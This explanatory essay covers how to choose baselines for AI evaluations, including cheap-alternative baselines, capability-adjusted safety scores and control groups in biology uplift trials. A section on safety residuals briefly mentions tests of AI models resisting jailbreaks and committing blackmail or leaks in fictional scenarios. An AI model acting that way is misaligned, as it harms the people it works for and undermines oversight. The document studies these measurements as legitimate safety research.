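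Kulveit and colleagues object more broadly to testing AI alone against people alone. They argue that such tests steer developers towards replacing workers and neglect skills that matter in joint work, such as asking questions and admitting uncertainty. They cite Bansal and colleagues' finding that the most accurate model can be a worse partner than a less accurate one, because people struggle to predict when it will be wrong. They also cite a study in which feedback from a language model helped non-experts write better, but letting the model do the writing made experts' work worse.

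One proposal has three levels of testing. AI developers would still test models alone to screen for basic abilities, then use simulated users to try out ways for people and AI to work together, and finally test systems close to release with real people. For software, evaluators would give programmers real bug reports and compare four conditions: a programmer alone, AI alone, both working at the same time, and both taking turns. Evaluators would measure the quality and speed of the work, whether programmers accepted the right suggestions, and how well programmers did later without AI.

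The claim that benchmarks push developers towards replacing workers is plausible, but the paper offers little direct evidence for it. Its argument about measurement is stronger. Suppose a lawyer finds 80% of the errors in a contract, an AI model finds 85%, and the two together find 90%. The model beats the lawyer by 5 points when they work separately, but it improves the lawyer's own result by 10. If the lawyer already finds 88% with a free assistant, though, the new model adds only 2 points. None of the four proposed conditions gives people an older or cheaper assistant, so the design would need a fifth to measure a gain over replacement level. Trials that compare people with and without AI have the same problem when the people without it could easily get a free model.

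Testing people and AI together is also slow and expensive, and the results depend on how good the participants are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge both problems and think measuring that skill is a good place to start.

### Human baselines stay still

The best reason to keep human baselines is that they don't change whenever a company releases a model. By contrast, GPT-5.4's gain over the best open-weight model nearly halved in less than seven weeks. On the Remote Labor Index, graders compare every model's work with the same freelancers' work, so a rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must come from the AI systems, their testing conditions or the graders. Evaluators need a fixed reference like this to follow progress over several years, even if no user would choose it as an alternative.

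A fixed baseline becomes less useful once AI passes it almost every time. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the professionals' work in GDPval with the output of increasingly strong models, which would keep the test informative but give up the fixed reference. An evaluator could keep that reference by publishing comparisons with both the professionals and the models.

Human baselines are stable only if evaluators preserve the original work and the conditions under which it was done. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public GDPval tasks assume a date that has since passed, such as a request to forecast the energy market in early 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened, which the professional could not do. Recruiting new people wouldn't restore the old baseline, because many professionals now use AI at work. Hackenburg and colleagues had to disable copying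 and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human persuaders' messages.

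## Setting a baseline for each task category

Each task category needs its own baseline because a cheap alternative may do well in one category and poorly in another. For example, a free open-weight model may fix software bugs almost as well as a new model but be little help with a failed laboratory experiment. A single baseline for both tasks would then make the new model's gain look too large in software and too small in the laboratory.

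### Positional adjustments in baseball

Few players field well enough to play shortstop, so teams accept weaker batting from those who do. Baseball-Reference's *Position Player WAR Calculations and Details* gives averages of .697 for shortstops and .797 for first basemen on a standard batting measure. Baseball-Reference combines such differences with evidence of how players' fielding changes when they switch positions. It then adds or subtracts the following runs for every 1,350 innings, or 150 full games.

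| Position | Adjustment in runs |
|---|---|
| Catcher | +9 |
| Shortstop | +7 |
| Second base | +3 |
| Centre field | +2.5 |
| Third base | +2 |
| Left field, right field | −7 |
| First base | −9.5 |
| Designated hitter | −15 |

A designated hitter bats but doesn't field. Suppose a catcher and a designated hitter both bat 20 runs better than the league average over a full season, and the catcher fields as well as an average catcher. The catcher is then worth 29 runs more than an average player, and the designated hitter is worth 5 runs more. At ten runs per win, the difference between them is 2.4 wins. The catcher is worth more because a team that lost him would struggle to find another catcher who hits that well.

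Clearing the Fog's *Technical Details*, from a personal site on baseball statistics, combines the positional adjustment with replacement level into a single figure for each position. An average season is worth about 8 runs above replacement for a designated hitter and perhaps 30 for a shortstop. The equivalent for AI is a separate baseline for each category of task.

Batting alone can't explain the adjustments in the table, although an older page on Baseball-Reference describes a position's value as inversely proportional to how well its average player hits. Designated hitters batted worse than first basemen (.764 against .797), yet their adjustment is 5.5 runs lower because they don't field. Analysts also disagree about the size of the adjustments. FanGraphs gives a catcher 12.5 runs and takes 17.5 from a designated hitter, a spread of 30 runs compared with 24 in the table.

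The adjustments change as the game changes. Baseball-Reference's adjustment for first base is 0 for 1871, −5 for 1903 and −9.5 today, because the position used to demand better fielding.

### Drawing the categories

Evaluators can group tasks by skill (such as writing code), by occupation (such as nursing) or by threat (such as attacks on computer networks). Whichever they choose, a category is suitable for a baseline if the same cheap alternative can be used for all its tasks.

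Occupations often fail this test. For example, a free assistant can summarize a lawyer's case file but can't question a witness. Activities that many occupations share are more promising. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein et al., 2026) sorts benchmark questions using 27 cognitive work activities from O*NET, a US government classification of jobs. One of these activities is scheduling work, and the same software could do that for a hospital and a building firm.

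Grouping by threat suits safety decisions, because a company must decide whether a model is too dangerous in a given domain to release. But an attacker's work includes very different tasks. GLM-5.2 came closer to closed models on AISI's short cyber tasks than on the long simulated attacks, so it is a better substitute for them on short tasks.

An evaluator can check a proposed category by calculating how much a user would gain from switching between alternatives within it. Suppose half the forecasts in a category are about monthly sales and half are about elections. The table gives invented figures for the share of forecasts accurate enough to be useful.

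| | Sales | Elections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical method | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Open-weight language model | 55% | 70% | 62.5% |
| The better of the two for each | 80% | 70% | 75% |

If the evaluator chooses one alternative for the whole category, the baseline is 62.5%. But a sensible user would forecast sales with the statistical method and elections with the language model, and get 75%. Using the single baseline would overstate a new system's gain by 12.5 points, so the evaluator should split the category.

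The same check works for any category:

loss from using one alternative = average of the best scores on each task type − best average score of any one alternative

This loss is never negative, and with few tasks of each type, luck will usually make it look positive even when one alternative really is best for every type. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if the loss is clearly larger than the margin of error.

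Benchmark labels are a poor guide to which tasks belong together. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) grouped eight safety benchmarks by how similarly they rated 134 models. HarmBench, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are all presented as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet each fell into a different group. Do-Not-Answer was grouped with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and AdvBench with a test about health.

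If two tests rank the available models in the same order, the same model will be the best alternative on both, so grouping tests by their rankings is a reasonable starting point for categories. But these groups may partly reflect how the tests are marked. Of the eight tests, only AdvBench and the health test use a program to search the answers for set phrases.

### Five illustrative baselines

The table below is an illustration. Evaluators have not agreed on these alternatives, and each row would change for a different user or cost limit.

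| Task category | Plausible cheap alternative | Source of data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | The best affordable open-weight model, retrying until the program passes its tests | Benchmarks of real bugs, such as SWE-bench Verified | The models may have seen the bugs and their fixes in training |
| Forecasting | A well-tuned combination of statistical methods | Rolling-origin tests on an organisation's own records | It needs a long history, so it can't forecast one-off events |
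| Laboratory troubleshooting | Web search, published protocols and a free assistant | Trials in which people work on laboratory problems with these tools | Trials are slow and small, and written problems leave out manual skill |
| Cyber operations | An open-weight model combined with existing attack software | AISI's simulated networks and CAISI's tests of exploit development | There are few long simulations |
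| Persuasion | An older chatbot, or one message sent to everybody | Randomized trials that measure opinions before and after | Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people, who are rarely the alternative |

These rows use different scales: the share of bugs fixed for software repair, average error for forecasting, and the shift on a 100-point scale of agreement for persuasion. An evaluator can report the gain in each row, but averaging the gains would be meaningless without a way to convert between the scales.

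### When a baseline changes the ranking

Subtracting a baseline often makes no difference to which model comes first. If models X and Y take the same test and the baseline is b, the difference between their gains is

(X − b) − (Y − b) = X − Y

Y stays as far ahead or behind as it was. The ratio to the baseline and the share of errors removed also keep the order within a category the same, because both rise whenever the score rises.

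A baseline does matter for comparing one model's gains across categories. Suppose the cheap alternative scores 80 in code and 35 in laboratory work.

| | Code | Laboratory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 35 | 57.5 |
| X's score | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Y's score | 84 | 50 | 67 |
| X's gain | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Y's gain | 4 | 15 | 9.5 |
| X's share of errors removed | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Y's share of errors removed | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

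Y adds far more over the baseline in the laboratory than in code, even though its scores are much higher in code. A safety team that looked only at the scores would wrongly worry more about code.

Baselines also help when models have taken different tests. If X had taken only the code test, its average would be 90, 23 points higher than Y's average over both tests. Measured by gain, X would lead by only half a point (10 against 9.5), because subtracting the baseline removes most of the advantage of taking the easier test.

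When both models take both tests, Y leads by two points whether we average the scores or the gains, but X leads on the average share of errors removed. X is 6 points ahead in code and 10 behind in laboratory work, so it leads overall whenever a point in code has more than 10/6, or 1.67, times the weight of a point in laboratory work. Dividing by the errors that the baseline leaves gives a point in code 3.25 times the weight, because it counts for 1/20 and a point in laboratory work counts for 1/65.

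These hidden weights depend on the baseline. If the cheap alternative scored 60 in code instead of 80, code would have only 1.63 times the weight of laboratory work, and Y would lead slightly (0.415 against 0.413), even though neither model had changed. An evaluator who rescales gains before averaging them should therefore publish the implied weights.

### Weights and the missing common unit

Baseball analysts can add up batting, fielding and baserunning because they measure all of them in runs. Baseball-Reference estimates that an extra base adds about 0.20 runs and an extra out subtracts about 0.48, so a baserunner who gains 20 more bases than average and makes three fewer outs has added 5.44 runs. Analysts can estimate these values from teams' scoring records and check the conversion from runs to wins against the standings. Even so, Baseball-Reference is on its third method for that conversion,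 according to its *WAR Explained, Converting Runs to Wins*.

AI has no agreed unit equivalent to the win. Money works for tasks that people buy, which is why the frontier cost-of-pass and autoflation use it. Human working time is another option, but an hour of a programmer's time and an hour of a virologist's can have very different consequences. For dangerous tasks, the natural unit would be expected harm, but nobody has the records needed to estimate how much harm follows from one more success on a laboratory test.

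Without a common unit, any average depends on someone's choice of weights. Haupt and colleagues point out that a plain average treats every question as equally valuable, and they ask which weights would be best if AI developers respond to benchmarks by working on whatever raises their score. For a single item, their answer is

weight = w × x / (x + r × s)

Here w is how much society values an improvement, x is how easily developers can achieve one, s is how much the score varies by chance, and r is how much developers dislike risk. If w is 1, x is 4 and r × s is 1, the weight is 0.8. If a noisier score raises r × s to 4, the weight falls to 0.5, because developers would otherwise bear a lot of risk for an uncertain reward.

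The value w has to come from a moral or political judgement. Haupt and colleagues base it on a survey of 1,500 workers, who said which tasks they wanted AI to do and where they wanted people to stay involved. By that standard, none of the mathematics benchmarks they examined was among the most valuable. They acknowledge that workers' preferences leave out consumers, students and effects on safety, so a survey of security officials would probably produce very different values of w.

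The formula is useful for someone who wants to steer developers. A buyer who only wants to choose between two models can weight each category by its share of their own work. In the example, if every success has the same value, X is the better choice for anyone whose tasks are more than 62.5% code.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids choosing weights for categories by estimating one capability figure for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind its Epoch Capabilities Index:

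expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula adds this slope to CAISI's ability formula. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

WeirdML tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, so comparing them shows the effect of the slope.

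| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end provide little information. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to these two.

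The index makes it easy to compare models that have taken different tests, and the gain over a cheap alternative is the difference between two scores. Suppose a new model scores 156 and the best open-weight model scores 148, about the lead GPT-5.4 had when it came out. The formula predicts a lead of 15 percentage points on WeirdML and 27 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. If that still holds, a lead of 8 points means a time horizon about three times as long.

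This convenience depends on assuming that one number can describe a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, calls this assumption over-simplified. Under the formula, the model with the higher capability should do better on every benchmark. X beats Y in code but loses to it in laboratory work, and the formula can only treat that reversal as noise.

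The evidence suggests that a single number summarizes general capability fairly well but safety poorly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that one component explained 70.8% of the variation in chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. Using a related method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained only 47% of the variation across their eight safety benchmarks, and that it took three factors to explain 77%.

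Even for capability, the remaining 29% could matter a lot in a dangerous domain. Epoch AI warns that a specialized model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly on biology could rank below a free general assistant and still be the best available help in a laboratory. The index is therefore useful for tracking overall progress, but an assessment of a particular threat needs its own baseline.

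### Baselines predicted from general capability

More capable models often do better on safety benchmarks without any extra work on safety. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such improvements as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks allow this, they gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, which was its position along the direction in which the models' results on the 12 capability benchmarks varied most. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

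| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts written to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
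| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users whatever the reason. But developers will go on releasing more capable models anyway, so the safety that comes with capability is a kind of replacement level for safety research. To measure what a safety method adds, an evaluator can predict each model's safety score from its capability and subtract the prediction:

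residual = actual safety score − safety score predicted from capability

Suppose the prediction is 50% for a model with a capability score of 0 and rises by 5 points for each unit of capability. A model with a capability score of 6 should get 80%, so if it gets 82%, its residual is 2 points. A model with a capability score of 1 should get 55%, so if it gets 65%, its residual is 10 points. The first model is safer on this test, but the second exceeds its prediction by more. Subtracting the prediction can reverse the order of two models even on a single benchmark, because the prediction differs between models.

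If capability and safety are unrelated, the prediction is the same for every model and the adjustment changes nothing. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency to take unsafe actions, comes close to this case because it found little relation between that tendency and general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and had one of the highest tendencies, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also very capable but had a much lower one.

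Ren and colleagues report correlations but don't calculate residuals. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated them in *Safety, or Just Capability?* for up to 22 models released in 2024–25. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used ranks instead of raw scores. They removed the part of each model's safety rank that its capability rank predicted, did the same for several other kinds of behaviour, and checked whether the residuals were related.

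One of their safety benchmarks, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an AI agent carries out. Models that did better on it than their capability predicted also tended to do better than predicted at resisting jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only 0.13, which could easily be chance with 19 models. Doing better than predicted on AgentHarm is evidence that a model will refuse other harmful requests, but it is little evidence of whether the model would blackmail someone.

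The choice of metric can matter as much as the adjustment. Another benchmark in the study, R-Judge, asks models to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.71 with average accuracy on the two kinds of record, but only 0.16 with accuracy on the safe records alone. R-Judge's official metric is the F1 score, and there is a very cheap way to do well on it. If a share q of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time gets

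F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

With 52.7% of records unsafe, this comes to 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested. Evaluators should check a safety score against a trivial rule like this one before they adjust it for capability.

A model can also have a positive residual because it lacks skill. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score better by being less capable. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models in the main comparison, and it was one of the weakest on GPQA. Adjusting for knowledge tests corrects for this only to the extent that those tests also reflect skill at using tools.

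Excessive caution is another possible cause. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that scored well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. A developer could raise a model's HarmBench residual by training it to refuse more requests of every kind.

The prediction also doesn't show what would happen if a developer made a given model more capable. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and compared their accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU with how often attacks on them succeeded. Across all 100 combinations of model and language, the correlation was −0.47, so attacks seemed to work less often where models were more capable. When *XL-SafetyBench* removed the averages for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03. The original correlation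 came almost entirely from differences between whole models and whole languages, which have many possible causes besides capability.

Residuals are relative to the models the evaluator used for the prediction, and with an ordinary straight-line fit they average zero across that group. The average would still be zero if every new model became more dangerous at the same rate. Suppose capable models average 80% on WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, and a new one scores 76%. Its residual is 4 points on the safe side, though it may know far more about biological weapons than any model from two years earlier.

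Ren and colleagues doubt that adjusting scores afterwards will work in practice. Early research on whether image classifiers can handle blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later researchers gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, such as those for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

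Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared error of the stated probabilities. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always states 60%. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, because the score also penalizes wrong answers. Calibration error, which compares only confidence and accuracy, is zero for both. Among the chat models, the correlation with accuracy on MMLU was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for calibration error.

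## Control groups in studies of dangerous uplift

Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, whereas the safety benchmarks in the last section test a model on its own. Researchers copy the design of a medical trial, randomly assigning volunteers to a treatment group, which can use the model, or a control group, which can't. Both groups attempt the same task, usually a harmless or hypothetical version of a dangerous one. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

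The control group's success rate is the baseline, so it depends on what researchers let that group use. A drug trial can give its control group a placebo, but there is no placebo for a language model, and hardly anyone works without any technology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes uplift trials as a direct way to measure what a model adds, and notes that they are increasingly cited in decisions about releasing models. How useful a trial is for such a decision depends heavily on what the control group could use.

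### One model, three control groups

Suppose 15% of people complete a task with access to a new model. The table gives invented results for three possible control groups, and the number of people a trial would need in each group to reliably detect the difference from 15%.

| The control group may use | Control group's success rate | Uplift in points | Uplift as a ratio | People needed per group |
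|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 13 | 7.5 | 70 |
| Web search | 6% | 9 | 2.5 | 180 |
| Web search and an open-weight model | 12% | 3 | 1.25 | 2,030 |

Web search triples the success rate from 2% with no tools to 6%, the open-weight model doubles it to 12%, and the new model raises it by another quarter, to 15%. A trial whose control group has no tools therefore measures a 7.5-fold increase, which includes the gains people could have got from search and the open-weight model. For someone who can already download the open-weight model, the new model adds only 3 percentage points.

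The last column comes from a standard formula, where s is the treatment group's success rate and b is the control group's:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s(1 − s) + b(1 − b)] / (s − b)²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided 5% test, so a trial of a useless model would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 is for 80% power, so the trial would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With web search as the control, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.184 / 0.0081, or about 180. Adding the open-weight model makes the difference a third as large, and the trial then needs about eleven times as many people, mainly because the formula squares the difference.

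The largest laboratory trial so far had about 77 people per group. A trial of that size would detect a 9-point uplift about 45% of the time and a 3-point uplift about 8% of the time. If it measured a 3-point uplift, the 95% interval would run from about −8 to 14 points, so it couldn't rule out that the new model doubles the success rate. A trial with a more realistic control group is more likely to find "no significant difference", but that finding also proves less.

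### Novices in a laboratory

Early trials used written tasks. In 2024, OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a language model, on tasks related to biological attacks. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested physical work instead. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together model a process with dangerous uses.

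The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The 77 people in the treatment group had the same resources plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

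Four people in the treatment group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the control group's or raising it to about 2.6 times the control group's.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that the AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was about 86%. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These analyses use more of the data than the original comparison, but the researchers didn't plan them before seeing the results.

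The trial is good evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It also makes a fivefold increase on a typical task very unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a doubling. Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the control group and 27% of the treatment group would complete the core sequence, a ratio of 2.25. Both groups did far worse than predicted, but a ratio of 2.25 is still inside all three intervals.

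The low success rates also made it harder for the trial to detect an effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group to succeed, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, also notes that the high failure rate in both groups reduced the trial's statistical power.

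Some results suggest a real benefit. On one basic task, 68.8% of the treatment group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. However, this comparison is less reliable because the people who dropped out of one group may differ from those who dropped out of the other. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher in the treatment group.

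The control group could also use YouTube, which both groups rated as more helpful than any single AI model. That makes sense for manual skills, which are easier to learn by watching someone. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the project harder, but newer models and more practised users could do better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several AI developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

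### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Its 57 novices worked on written questions, programming tasks and design problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The control group could search the web but not use language models, and had to use Google's "Web" tab to avoid its AI summaries. The treatment group could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

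Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them, a ratio of about 3.5. The paper says that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but the 95% interval for that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies.

On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, so this doesn't show that a novice with AI is generally better than an expert.

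Novices using models often did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, and novices using models scored 25.3%. Someone who copied a good model's answers would have shown a larger uplift, so the measured uplift probably understates what a practised user could achieve on such questions.

The design has weaknesses. Only the 47 participants with a scientific or technical background, who did the programming and design tasks, were randomly assigned. The other ten answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without the models. This controls for differences between people, but it means that most of the question-and-answer results come from just ten people.

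On one set of tasks, the treatment group's advantage disappeared. It scored 53.4%, and the control group scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because they had given everyone the key published paper, so participants no longer had to find it. If so, one good document was enough to replace the model. But this explanation is uncertain, because the instructions accidentally left out a required section and some models refused to help.

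### Trials by AI developers

Developers' own trials are usually much smaller. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic with 8 to 10 people per group. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the control group had only basic internet resources. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic found notable uplift in its trials, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safety measures to Claude Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trials for six other developers, including OpenAI, presumably because it counted only recent models.

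Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a later trial with two baselines. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete laboratory protocol. Six had only the internet, ten had the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Graders looked for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

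The Mythos group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic calls the Mythos group's improvement over the internet-only group significant, but says only that the Mythos group did better on average than the Opus 4.6 group. Even the averages are unstable with so few people. In a previous trial, people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, although they had four days instead of three to do the 16 hours of work.

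No participant produced a protocol without critical failures. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable, a standard that doesn't depend on how the control group performs.

Another exercise in the same system card, also called an uplift trial, had no control group. All ten biologists used Mythos Preview, and expert graders judged how much it had helped them. The graders considered the results consistent with those for earlier models, but the exercise did not measure how well biologists do without the model.

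Outsiders have questioned how much such small exercises can show. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with Anthropic that this later model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. But it objects that the conclusion depends on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check.

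Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that used an existing open-weight model, Kimi K3, as the baseline. Before releasing Beam, also an open-weight model, the company gave it to ten people without a scientific background and gave Kimi K3 to another ten. Participants had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical biological task, using only their assigned model.

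Beam users scored 0.4 on average, 6.2 points below the 6.6 average in the baseline group, which used Kimi K3. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, and without this person the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference between the groups isn't statistically significant.

The trial can't establish the paper's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift, because it compared Beam only with Kimi K3 and had no group without AI. A group of ten is also too small to rule out help for a minority of users. If two people in ten score above zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 56%.

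### Why the results differ

The table sets these control conditions side by side.

| Trial | Participants | Control group could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Internet with AI tools blocked | 5.2% completed the core sequence with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at a computer | Web search without AI summaries | Accuracy of over 17% with models, about 5% without |
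| Anthropic, 2026 | 28 biologists writing a protocol | Internet only, or Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
| Reflection AI | 20 novices writing a plan | Kimi K3 only | Average score of 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3 |

The control groups can't explain the gap between the results of Hong and Zhang. Both groups had the internet without AI and similarly low success rates, and both trials tested models from around the middle of 2025. The gap more likely comes from the kind of work involved. A language model can answer a written question, and the novice only has to recognize and submit the answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the instructions by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. The core sequence also counted as complete only if the novice succeeded at all three of its separate tasks.

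The trials also differed in what they measured and whom they tested. Ten of Zhang's participants answered many questions each, which gives far more data than one success or failure per person. Anthropic's participants already had scientific training, so we can infer little about novices from their results.

Reflection AI's trial differs from the others mainly in its baseline, Kimi K3. Beam could be much better than the internet alone and still show no gain over Kimi K3. The result may help someone decide whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from models already in circulation, but it shouldn't be compared with uplift measured against the internet.

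### What goes wrong with control groups

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies in biology, computer security, education and other fields. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. A study of that size split into two groups has about 55 people in each, far fewer than the 180 needed for the comparison with web search in the invented example.

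One common problem is that people in the control group use AI anyway. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get hold of the experimental drug, but a participant with internet access can open a chatbot in seconds. If a share c of the control group secretly uses the model and does as well as the treatment group, then

measured uplift = (1 − c) × true uplift

In the invented example, if a fifth of the group limited to web search uses the new model, the measured uplift falls from 9 points to 7.2, and the number of people needed per group rises from about 180 to 300. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

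Blocking the AI built into search engines, as Hong and Zhang both did, keeps the control group from using it. But even a trial run in 2026 then compares AI against a pre-AI baseline.

The model can also change during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests while the team was designing its experiment, and that the earlier version was no longer available. In the laboratory trial, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the end and the treatment group got access to it, so the result covers a changing set of models.

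Models used in a trial are often out of date by the time the results are published. One trial finished its laboratory work in August 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. An evaluator can rerun a benchmark on a new model in a day, but repeating an uplift trial means recruiting new people, who may by then be better at using AI. Paskov and colleagues note that safety decisions often depend on how much a model will help people after they have practised with it for years, which a trial of today's users doesn't measure.

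The participants and tasks in these studies are substitutes for real attackers and attacks. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, whose motives are different. They also have to choose one way of carrying out an attack, and finding no uplift for that method doesn't rule out uplift for others. Participants know whether they have the model, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

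The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several remedies.

| Difficulty | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Control groups differ between studies | State which tools the model would replace, and agree on standard control conditions for common settings |
| Control participants use AI | Provide restricted laptops, block websites, keep the groups apart, and let people admit violations afterwards without penalty |
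| The model changes | Get the provider to guarantee one fixed version for the length of the study |
| Participants vary in skill with AI | Train everyone, or measure skill first and spread it evenly across the groups |
| Studies are expensive and hard to compare | Share a library of tasks, and try out designs on AI agents before recruiting people |
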